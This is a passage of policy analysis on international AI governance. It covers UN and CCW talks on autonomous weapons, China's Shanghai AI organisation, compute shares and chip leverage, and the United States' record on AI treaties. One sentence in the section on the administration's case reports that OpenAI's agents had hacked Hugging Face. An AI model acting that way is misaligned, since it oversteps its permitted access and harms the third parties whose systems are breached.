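In October 2026 the disarmament committee went further and called for states to negotiate an instrument. The vote was 163 in favour and five against, with nine abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

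Support for these resolutions barely changed in three years, but the United States went from voting for the first to voting against the latest. In between, the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration, and the text moved from collecting views to calling for negotiations. It is unclear from these votes alone how much each change contributed to the reversal, but another vote from December 2025 suggests that the change of administration mattered.

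On the same day as the autonomous weapons resolution, the Assembly voted 167 to five for a resolution on military AI in general, which set up informal exchanges of views among states in Geneva. According to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. Because the exchanges were only informal, these governments were objecting to more than the burden of a treaty.

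China's position is less clear. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described it to the news agency AFP as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Abstaining lets China avoid opposing most of the developing world without promising to restrain its own weapons programmes.

### The November 2026 conference

On the last scheduled day of the experts' final session, 4 September 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia had put the outcome in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Citizen Digital, 2026) reports that the session still ended in consensus, which the Dutch foreign minister announced that weekend. The consensus left open whether the elements would become binding.

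That question went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. The ICRC and campaign groups wanted binding rules within a year.

Russia stopped the conference before it could discuss any of this. It objected to observers, including the EU and civil society groups, taking part in the debate, and the parties could not adopt an agenda without consensus on that point. Six hours later, the Swiss president of the conference was still trying to resolve the dispute. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

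The talks on AI weapons ended on 21 November 2026. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed the parties to working on a binding text, whereas an "instrument" could turn out to be a declaration. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Any party can then block that recommendation too.

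Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The record gives her some support, since the parties had previously allowed the experts only to formulate "elements" of an instrument and have now agreed to develop the instrument itself by 2028. The ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but the Secretary-General's target of a binding treaty by the end of 2026 will not be met. Nakamitsu also regretted that the procedural dispute had kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules while civilian casualties were rising.

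Accounts differ on how far the United States was responsible. Løvold's title blames both the United States and Russia. But diplomats said that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith while the American delegates looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. The two accounts are compatible, because the United States wanted an outcome that need not be binding, and Russia's obstruction produced one without the United States having to block anything.

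Opposition to a binding text went well beyond these two governments. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the makers of AI weapons that preferred a non-binding agreement. According to the same report, European and NATO states, as well as China and Iran, expressed support for a new protocol or readiness to work on one. These accounts are hard to reconcile for Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye, which may have been willing to discuss a protocol but not to commit to one in advance.

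If so, Russia's refusal was convenient for several other governments, which could sound constructive knowing that the text would not get through. This may also apply to China, which expressed readiness for a protocol at talks where Russia was sure to object, but abstained from the vote in New York. Its statement at the talks is weaker evidence of support than a vote in favour would have been.

### Whether to leave the consensus forum

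There is a straightforward case for moving the talks out of the CCW, which has not restricted a new kind of weapon for about 30 years. When its members could not agree on cluster munitions, a group of states negotiated a ban outside it and adopted the treaty in 2008. Campaigners have wanted to repeat this since at least 2021, when Stop Killer Robots called the CCW a dead end and supporters of limits talked of willing states agreeing first and then putting pressure on the rest. After the November conference, Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against dangerous AI, blamed the consensus rule for an "empty agreement".

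Governments are more cautious than campaigners. Most states want negotiations: 163 voted for them in October, and the ICRC said after the conference that states "must find a way to deliver" on that vote. In Geneva, more than 100 states asked for new law, but all the parties then accepted a mandate that keeps the work in the CCW until 2028. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have formally proposed a separate treaty conference. Nakamitsu urged states to start work on the new mandate straight away.

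The CCW includes the states whose weapons matter most, which is one reason to keep negotiating there. Russia and the United States both voted against the October resolution, so a treaty among willing states might embarrass them but probably wouldn't bind them.

One reason to leave the CCW process is that it has already weakened the text. The experts' draft lost its limit to military targets, and in November the parties dropped the word "negotiate". Supporters who stay until 2028 could end up with a weaker text and still no American or Russian signature. They might reasonably decide to leave if the experts cannot agree to recommend a binding protocol by then.

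### The Shanghai organisation

China avoided both consensus and voting by drawing up its own plan for an organisation and inviting other states to join. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at its annual AI conference in Shanghai in 2025, and on 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference, representatives of 29 states signed an agreement to establish it. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

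According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The organisation will follow the purposes of the UN Charter, a "people-centered approach", and the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI, and to steer its development in a beneficial, safe and equitable direction.

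The agreement, as reported, contains little about what members may do with AI, and does not oblige them to limit, test or report on any AI system. Members will probably have to contribute to WAICO's budget and take part in its meetings, as is usual in international organisations. China, the only frontier state to sign, did not have to promise any restraint on its own models. The developing countries that joined presumably wanted access to technology and training. The Chinese foreign ministry has described the purpose as bridging the "AI divide".

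Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian states. Together with China, these are the 29 signatories of the Shanghai agreement. The United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and all EU members did not sign. No state in Europe or the Americas signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Council of Europe convention.

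Brazil, a member of the Shanghai organisation, was one of the seven countries that asked the CCW to start negotiations on autonomous weapons, so at least one government that wants binding limits on AI also saw value in joining. Russia signed in July, then refused four months later to let the CCW "negotiate". It apparently saw no contradiction, because membership places no obligations on its army.

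Whether the agreement is in force is unclear, because the reports of the signing give neither a required number of ratifications nor a date.

WAICO could do more than build goodwill for China. As a permanent organisation with a secretariat, it could later host talks on safety standards, and its members might accept more obligations from a body they helped to found than from one they see as Western. But any resulting rules would bind at most one frontier state, China. The United States would also have some reason to treat anything drafted there as Chinese policy, however sensible its content.

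### How much a text demands and who signs it

States have signed two texts that demanded little of them, but they have not agreed to negotiate the one that would restrict weapons. This suggests that drafters must choose between a demanding text and the signatures of powerful states. The American signature on the Council of Europe convention supports this, since letting states choose how to cover private companies removed most of the burden. So does the fact that only the EU has ratified the convention.

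Neither the United States nor China signed the other's agreement, although both agreements demanded little on AI development. An agreement's sponsor and setting can also deter states for reasons unrelated to the technology, and these reasons differ from state to state. A commitment to democracy and the rule of law is easy for Canada or Japan to sign, but much harder for China, whose government would be accepting a standard by which others would judge its political system. For the United States, joining WAICO would not limit any American company, but it would support a rival's claim to lead the governance of AI.

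Votes on non-binding texts show the same pattern. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States had reached an understanding with China on human control over nuclear decisions a year earlier, but it voted against this resolution, which other states had written. Britain, France and Russia also voted against it. Part of the reason may be that the resolution refers to eliminating nuclear weapons, a goal that nuclear powers do not like to endorse in words that others can quote back to them.

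The most hopeful evidence for a convention comes from the talks on autonomous weapons, the forum that has disappointed its supporters most. In September 2026 the United States, China, Russia and India did not block a text that had taken three years to draft and contained prohibitions. They let it through on condition that its legal status stayed open, and after the prohibitions had been narrowed to roughly what existing law requires. A drafter who wants the United States and China to sign a convention could start from that text and ask what would persuade them to make it binding. Both would need some assurance that Russia was bound too, since neither has much reason to give up a weapon that Russia keeps.

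## Which states must sign for a convention to work?

Which states must sign depends on what the treaty restricts. Russia can wreck a treaty on autonomous weapons by staying out, because its army wants them. Its absence would matter much less to a treaty that limited the training of frontier AI, which Russian companies do not build.

A state is pivotal to a treaty if the treaty could not achieve its purpose without that state, even if every other country joined and complied. Even a powerful state is not pivotal if the treaty would still work without it.

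### How the answer changes with the text

A limit on frontier training is meant to stop anyone from building a more dangerous model, so a single capable holdout defeats it. The United States and China are therefore both essential, but they may not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues expect that a deal between the two without global enforcement would fail once the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. They think the two countries could persuade most other governments to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could sanction the rest.

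A ban on using AI to make biological weapons has a different set of pivotal states, which depends on who bears the duty. If developers had to make sure that their models could not help anyone build a pathogen, the pivotal states would be the homes of the companies with the most capable models. China would matter especially, because its companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. If the duty fell instead on companies that make DNA to order, any country with such a company might be pivotal, because a customer turned away by an American supplier could try one elsewhere.

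A liability regime can work without every state, though each absence shrinks it. If the United States stayed out, a Brazilian hospital would find it hard to collect from an American developer, but a court in a member state could still seize whatever property and revenue the company had there. The United States is essential only if the purpose is to compensate nearly all victims.

### Compute, companies and models

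Which states must sign a convention limiting frontier training depends first on who has the compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines customs records with estimates of domestic chip production. It puts the United States' share of the AI compute supplied since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

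The American share of each year's new compute was 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter's summary of the same research. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they were weaker.

Other methods give similar results for the United States. Epoch AI also counts known clusters, which are large groups of linked chips. In May 2025 it found the same shares that the UN's scientific panel reported, 75% American and 15% Chinese. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of electrical capacity at AI data centres in 2024, 67% of it American.

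China's share is harder to estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of the systems. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. That would be about 4% of the world total, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If the customs-based estimate includes none of these chips, China's share would be closer to 14%, still far below the American share.

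Ownership is as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Models are a little more widespread by the UN panel's simple count, but a chart by Poleg, updated in August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train notable models.

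The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in compute would suggest. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes it to be about seven months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates 6.5 months using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. The institute's analysis suggests that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

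Some measures show almost no gap between American and Chinese models. On Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. But these votes are a poor measure of dangerous abilities. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July, was significantly worse at cyber tasks than the newest American models.

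Distillation also complicates the forecast that China would catch up six months after an American pause. China might well reach the American level by then, but it would have no stronger American model left to copy, so its progress beyond that point could be slower.

### What a treaty without the two powers would cover

If a convention required its parties to monitor every large AI data centre on their territory, its most likely early members would be the countries whose leaders support the call for control of frontier models that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), these include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), though the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them at the launch.

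The supporters have at most about 16% of the compute in the customs-based estimate. All countries other than the United States and China have about 18%, and India, which is not a supporter, has 1.6%, according to the Indian news outlet ABP Live. The supporters' true share must be well below 16% because Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and many others also have some of the remaining compute. The cluster data imply a lower ceiling. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the bank MUFG, charts those data and gives the European Union less than 5% and all remaining countries 5%.

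| Parties to the convention | Maximum share, customs records | Maximum share, known clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the Finnish-Norwegian call | 16% | under 10% |
| The same, plus Britain, France, Japan and India | 18% | 10% |
| The same, plus China | 28% | 25% |
| The same, plus the United States | 100% | 100% |

The United States' signature matters more than all the others combined. If it joined before China, the convention could cover 90% of compute, based on the customs figures, but China could keep using the remaining 10% to train models about seven months behind the frontier, as it does now. A state's share of compute is therefore a poor substitute for the pivotal-state test. It matters more whether the state has enough compute to train a frontier model if it concentrates on doing so. Most compute is not currently used for that, and Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's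 AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers.

### Leverage over chips

A few states with little compute of their own can influence who gets more of it. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of advanced chips, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. South Korean companies make about 88% of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and Japan accounts for more than 90% of certain chip-making materials, according to closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an anonymous analysis.

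Export controls show how much denying a state technology can limit its AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

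A cut-off from new chips would also hurt quickly. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If a country could get no new chips while everyone else kept buying, its share of the world's compute would fall to about a quarter of its starting level in 14 months.

Export controls leak, however. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, which fits smuggling. Chip-making tools also reach China through Southeast Asia. The Netherlands and Japan remain China's main foreign sources of critical machines, but its imports from Singapore and Malaysia overtook direct imports from the United States in 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. A convention that relied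 on tracking chips would need signatures from the transit countries as well as the countries that make the chips.

The leverage works far better against a minor holdout than against the United States, because American companies design most of the chips, supply much of the equipment and own most of the finished chips. Governments may also have less control than the location of factories suggests. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where it produces, and notes that neither link by itself gives a government control. Swiss companies, for instance, supply nine elements of the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland.

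A treaty that limits training could hardly track new chips without Taiwan. But Taiwan is not a UN member and Beijing regards it as part of China, so it probably could not sign an ordinary UN convention. Drafters could copy the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined as a "separate customs territory", or rely on Taiwanese export law to apply the same rules. China would have to tolerate either arrangement.

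The Gulf states matter because foreign companies can run their chips in data centres there. If the UAE stayed outside the treaty, an American developer facing a limit at home might train a model in Abu Dhabi. The US government already worries about a similar gap. On 16 November 2026 it tightened its restrictions on overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the Gulf states depend on imported chips, so a treaty that included the chip suppliers could put pressure on the Gulf states.

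### Pax Silica

Most of the states with this kind of leverage have aligned with the United States. In December 2025 the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure technology supply chains. According to VOA (2026), the State Department announced another text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026, and the same six states signed it along with Britain, India, Qatar and the UAE.

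The signatories promise to act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions, to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry relies on. None of the reported provisions limits what a developer may train. The State Department had said Pax Silica did not aim to isolate any country, but a Chinese spokesperson responded to the new declaration by criticising "closed, exclusive groupings".

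Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed the declaration and also support the Finnish-Norwegian call, so they evidently see no conflict between wanting oversight of frontier AI and wanting a secure place in the American supply chain. Pax Silica would give a convention backed by Washington a ready-made group to keep chips from holdouts, but if Washington opposed a convention, it is hard to imagine Japan or South Korea withholding memory or materials to change its mind. Many American strategists would rather use such partnerships to win the AI race. In *The Compute Coalition*, for example, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead".

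The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, are not among the ten signatories. The Netherlands does support the Finnish-Norwegian call (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), and because of ASML it is perhaps the call's most useful supporter.

### Europe, India and Russia

The European Union's main asset is its market, because its AI Act can set conditions for any company that wants to sell there, wherever it trains its models. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, said the EU and the United States could already bind leading developers by enforcing existing laws, while a world agreement would take years to negotiate. This is a good argument for acting now, but enforcing existing laws doesn't replace a treaty. The EU cannot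 stop a company from training a model in Texas, even though it can keep that model off its market.

European governments are also divided. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reported that the Commission's president and the German chancellor backed the call to keep AI under human control, while France, Italy, Poland and Britain were absent from its launch. Norway's prime minister hoped Britain would take up the subject when it chairs the G20.

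France wants to become a frontier state itself. At the UN on 22 September 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and compute to build an open-source frontier model (정, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, 2026). He also wanted every region to have its own computing power and be able to audit the models it uses (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

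Macron's "third way" would help some treaties and hinder others. Its independent auditors would be useful to almost any convention. But a ceiling on training would forbid its joint model if that model were at the frontier, and nobody could recall an open model after its release. If the project succeeded, a training limit would need its hosts to sign. The whole EU has less than 5% of the world's AI compute, so that is some way off.

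India has talent and ambition but still lacks compute. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (2026) reports a data-centre boom encouraged by a 20-year tax holiday, though much of the domestic capacity sits idle. It describes India as central to the American strategy for exporting AI, despite the country's tradition of non-alignment, and India's signature on the San Francisco Declaration is consistent with that view. India would be pivotal to a treaty on autonomous weapons and may become pivotal to rules on hosting data centres.

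Russia has aligned itself with China by joining its AI organisation. It has at most part of the 18% of compute outside the frontier states, so a limit on frontier training could start without it. A weapons treaty would need Russia from the start, and so would a convention that combined military and civilian rules. Drafters who want to keep Russia from holding up civilian safety rules therefore have a strong reason to put them in a separate text.

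### Will more states become pivotal?

One objection to a short list of pivotal states is that training keeps getting cheaper. If the cost of a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a country far behind today may reach the present frontier in a few years. Small models are clearly improving too. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, performs comparably on several benchmarks to Grok 4, an xAI model with nearly 90 times as many parameters.

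The usual reply is that the frontier moves as well, because the leaders benefit from the same better methods and add compute much faster than anyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have around 15% of the world's compute, Europe 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%, which would leave the United States with nearly 70%. On these numbers, the United States and China would still be the two main contestants in the race.

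This reply works for a treaty that only seeks to manage the race, but not for a ban on a particular danger or a ceiling on training. The compute needed to build a model that can help design a pathogen falls every year, whatever the leaders are doing, and an open release spreads the ability at once. A ceiling on training would stop the leaders from advancing and so let others catch up, and states that were not pivotal at signing would become pivotal.

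Controls on chips could delay this, as could early recruitment of the states most likely to catch up, such as France and its partners. Finke considers a worse case, in which the NATO countries and China sign a limit while weaker AI states stay out. One of those states then buys enough chips to train at the limit and starts building. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends letting parties withdraw on four months' notice, in time to stay ahead. The short notice would make the treaty easier to sign, but it would also let any outsider with enough chips end it.

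## What has the United States agreed to and refused?

A limit on training frontier AI would have little effect without the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. The American government has repeatedly ruled out international control of AI since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, most recently at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In the same period it has accepted several non-binding texts on AI and discussed with China how the two countries might warn each other of AI accidents. It therefore does not reject all international cooperation on AI, and domestic politics might change what it will accept before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

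### The administration's case

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, and Kratsios repeated the phrase to the Council the next day.

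Most of these statements begin with an appeal to sovereignty. According to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026), Kratsios said that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI rules must be local because they serve the needs of particular people. In his view, international efforts either are purely symbolic or take away a country's right to decide for itself.

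The administration also argues that international rules would hold back growth. Trump told the General Assembly he would not "stifle growth" of AI, which he said would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. In New Delhi, Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he thinks the world abandoned for decades out of fear. He added that policies focused on speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. That last point suited his audience, since developing countries supply most of the votes for UN action on AI.

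Competition with China gives the administration another reason to refuse. Trump told the Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that whoever wins the technology wins, MeriTalk reported. His 2025 AI Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a policy goal, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. On this view, China could use a UN forum to gain influence over American companies.

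Finally, the administration distrusts the UN. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the UN's Global Dialogue kept up a "general atmosphere of fear". Trump's 2026 speech also rejected global taxes and global government and attacked the UN Human Rights Council (Qazinform, *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address*, 2026). He said the people now warning about AI are the same people who warned about global warming, which he falsely calls a hoax (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). The administration's hostility to the UN is not specific to AI, so better drafting would not overcome it, though moving the talks out of the UN might.

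The sovereignty argument is strong against a world regulator but much weaker against a treaty. A state exercises its sovereignty when it consents to a treaty, and a convention can leave all enforcement to national law, as the Council of Europe's does. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that sovereignty won't protect Americans from harm that starts abroad, such as a pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone in another country designed with AI. Kratsios did not address this in 2025. The administration's best answer is probably that it can coordinate with allies on such threats, but that does little about a laboratory in a non-allied country.

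Trump also rules out more than Kratsios does. Kratsios mostly objects to a "global regulator" and new governance structures, and a treaty in which the United States and China each policed their own companies would create neither. In Shenzhen, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Taken literally, that rules out a two-country limit on training as well.

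"SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the administration now uses to mean AI in general. Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "AI" with it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, so a treaty clause restricting superintelligence would need to define it. Otherwise, American officials could read the clause as covering every chatbot.

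The administration has become somewhat less dismissive of the dangers. In September 2025 Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". In 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, he told the Council about government work with AI companies on testing and spoke of balancing innovation with safety. Trump said in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. However, Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that Trump had also called the existential threat a "hoax" that September and said the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. Neither man has moved towards letting an international body deal with these dangers.

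### What it will accept

The American government says it supports international dialogue on AI as long as it does not lead to global governance. At the Security Council in 2026, Kratsios encouraged governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He cited domestic American measures, including evaluating new models with the companies that build them, running clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and clarifying how existing criminal law applies to harmful uses of AI.

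In practice, the United States prefers to choose whom it talks to. It stayed out of the July 2026 Geneva Dialogue, which was open to every state. A month earlier, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the government was talking to allies about joint responses to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The United States also discussed with China a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

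The administration has no general objection to international institutions that help spread American technology. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced an initiative on industry-led standards for AI agents. He also announced financing, some of it from a new World Bank fund, to help developing countries buy American AI systems.

### The record on AI texts

Under President Joe Biden, the United States was one of the main sponsors of international texts on AI. In November 2023, at the first AI safety summit, in Britain, it signed the Bletchley declaration with the EU and 27 other countries, including China. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks. The same year, the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. In 2024 it led the first UN General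 Assembly resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe convention.

Only the convention is a treaty, and Biden did not send it to the Senate in the four and a half months he had left. His government had also preferred a non-binding text on autonomous weapons. So even a president who favored international cooperation on AI left office without binding the country to any agreement on it.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, three weeks into Trump's second term, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed it. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry.

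A year later, at the New Delhi summit, the United States did sign. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, had hoped that more than 80 countries would endorse the declaration (Common Dreams, 2026). More than 80 did, including China. The text was voluntary and dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI. The White House had also been courting India, which later joined its supply-chain group, whereas the Paris summit took place in the EU, whose digital rules Vance had criticised.

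| Text | Date | President | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit declaration | November 2023 | Biden | Signed |
| First General Assembly resolution on AI | March 2024 | Biden | Drafted and led |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | Biden | Signed, not ratified |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Trump | Refused |
| Resolution creating the UN Panel and Dialogue | August 2025 | Trump | Let it pass without a vote |
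| APEC pact on AI | November 2025 | Trump | Accepted |
| Appointment of the UN Panel's members | February 2026 | Trump | Voted against |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Trump | Endorsed |

The APEC pact came from a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. Trump skipped the meeting after holding separate talks with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports that the members approved the pact along with a joint declaration. APEC decides by consensus, so the United States could have blocked it.

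The change of president explains much of this record but not the difference between Paris and New Delhi. Trump's government seems willing to endorse a text that promotes the use of AI, comes from a friendly host or a forum it accepts, and creates no body that could claim to oversee anyone. It opposed the UN Panel the same month it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so that endorsement is poor evidence that it would sign a convention.

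### Leaving international organisations

On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization and, for the second time, the Paris Agreement on climate change. His government later announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, which adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. In January 2026 he ordered the country to withdraw from 66 more international bodies and agreements, 31 of them connected to the UN.

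Those 66 include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the 1992 framework convention on climate change, which supporters of the UN's AI Panel cite as precedents. The Senate had approved the convention, so other governments have some reason to doubt that the United States would stay in an AI convention even if it ratified one.

It hasn't left everything. It remains in the Security Council and in the talks on autonomous weapons.

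### How the United States joins a treaty, and leaves one

The Constitution lets the president make treaties with the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. The president's officials negotiate the text, and the president or a representative signs it. The president then decides whether to send it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee usually considers it first. The Senate can attach conditions or never vote. If it consents, the president may still decline to ratify.

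The two-thirds vote the Senate needs to approve a treaty is hard to reach. In 2012 the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities fell five votes short, at 61 to 38, although it was largely modelled on American law. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons passed by 71 to 26 in 2010, and an amendment phasing down certain refrigerant gases passed by 69 to 27 in 2022. American manufacturers supported the refrigerants amendment because they were already selling the replacements.

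Approvals have also become rare. The Senate approved dozens of treaties in 2007 and 2008, many of them routine agreements on extradition and legal assistance. It approved only a handful during Biden's four years, including the admission of Finland and Sweden to NATO.

Presidents mostly avoid this route by making executive agreements, which bind the country in international law just as a treaty does. There are two main kinds:

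- A congressional-executive agreement needs a law that passes both houses by ordinary majorities, although in the Senate opponents can usually force a 60-vote threshold. Most trade agreements take this form.
- A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own powers and needs no vote. It cannot by itself give the president powers over private companies that the law does not already provide.

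The routes open to a president would therefore depend on what an AI convention required. A president could probably agree alone to notify China of AI incidents, because that mainly requires officials to contact their counterparts. A ceiling on training runs would restrict private companies, so it would almost certainly need a new law whichever route the president took. A 1961 law also forbids the president to accept militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons, including autonomous weapons, except through a treaty or with authority from Congress.

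The United States can leave a treaty much more easily than it can join one. Presidents of both parties have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. When senators sued over Jimmy Carter's termination of the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who has the power to end a treaty. A president can also disown a signature, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without congressional approval or a two-thirds vote in the Senate. It could try to protect an AI treaty the same way, though no court has ruled on such a law.

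### What could change before January 2029

Only the president can open negotiations or sign a convention for the United States, so domestic pressure cannot produce one before January 2029 unless Trump agrees. Pressure might still persuade him, or lead to laws and institutions that would be in place for his successor.

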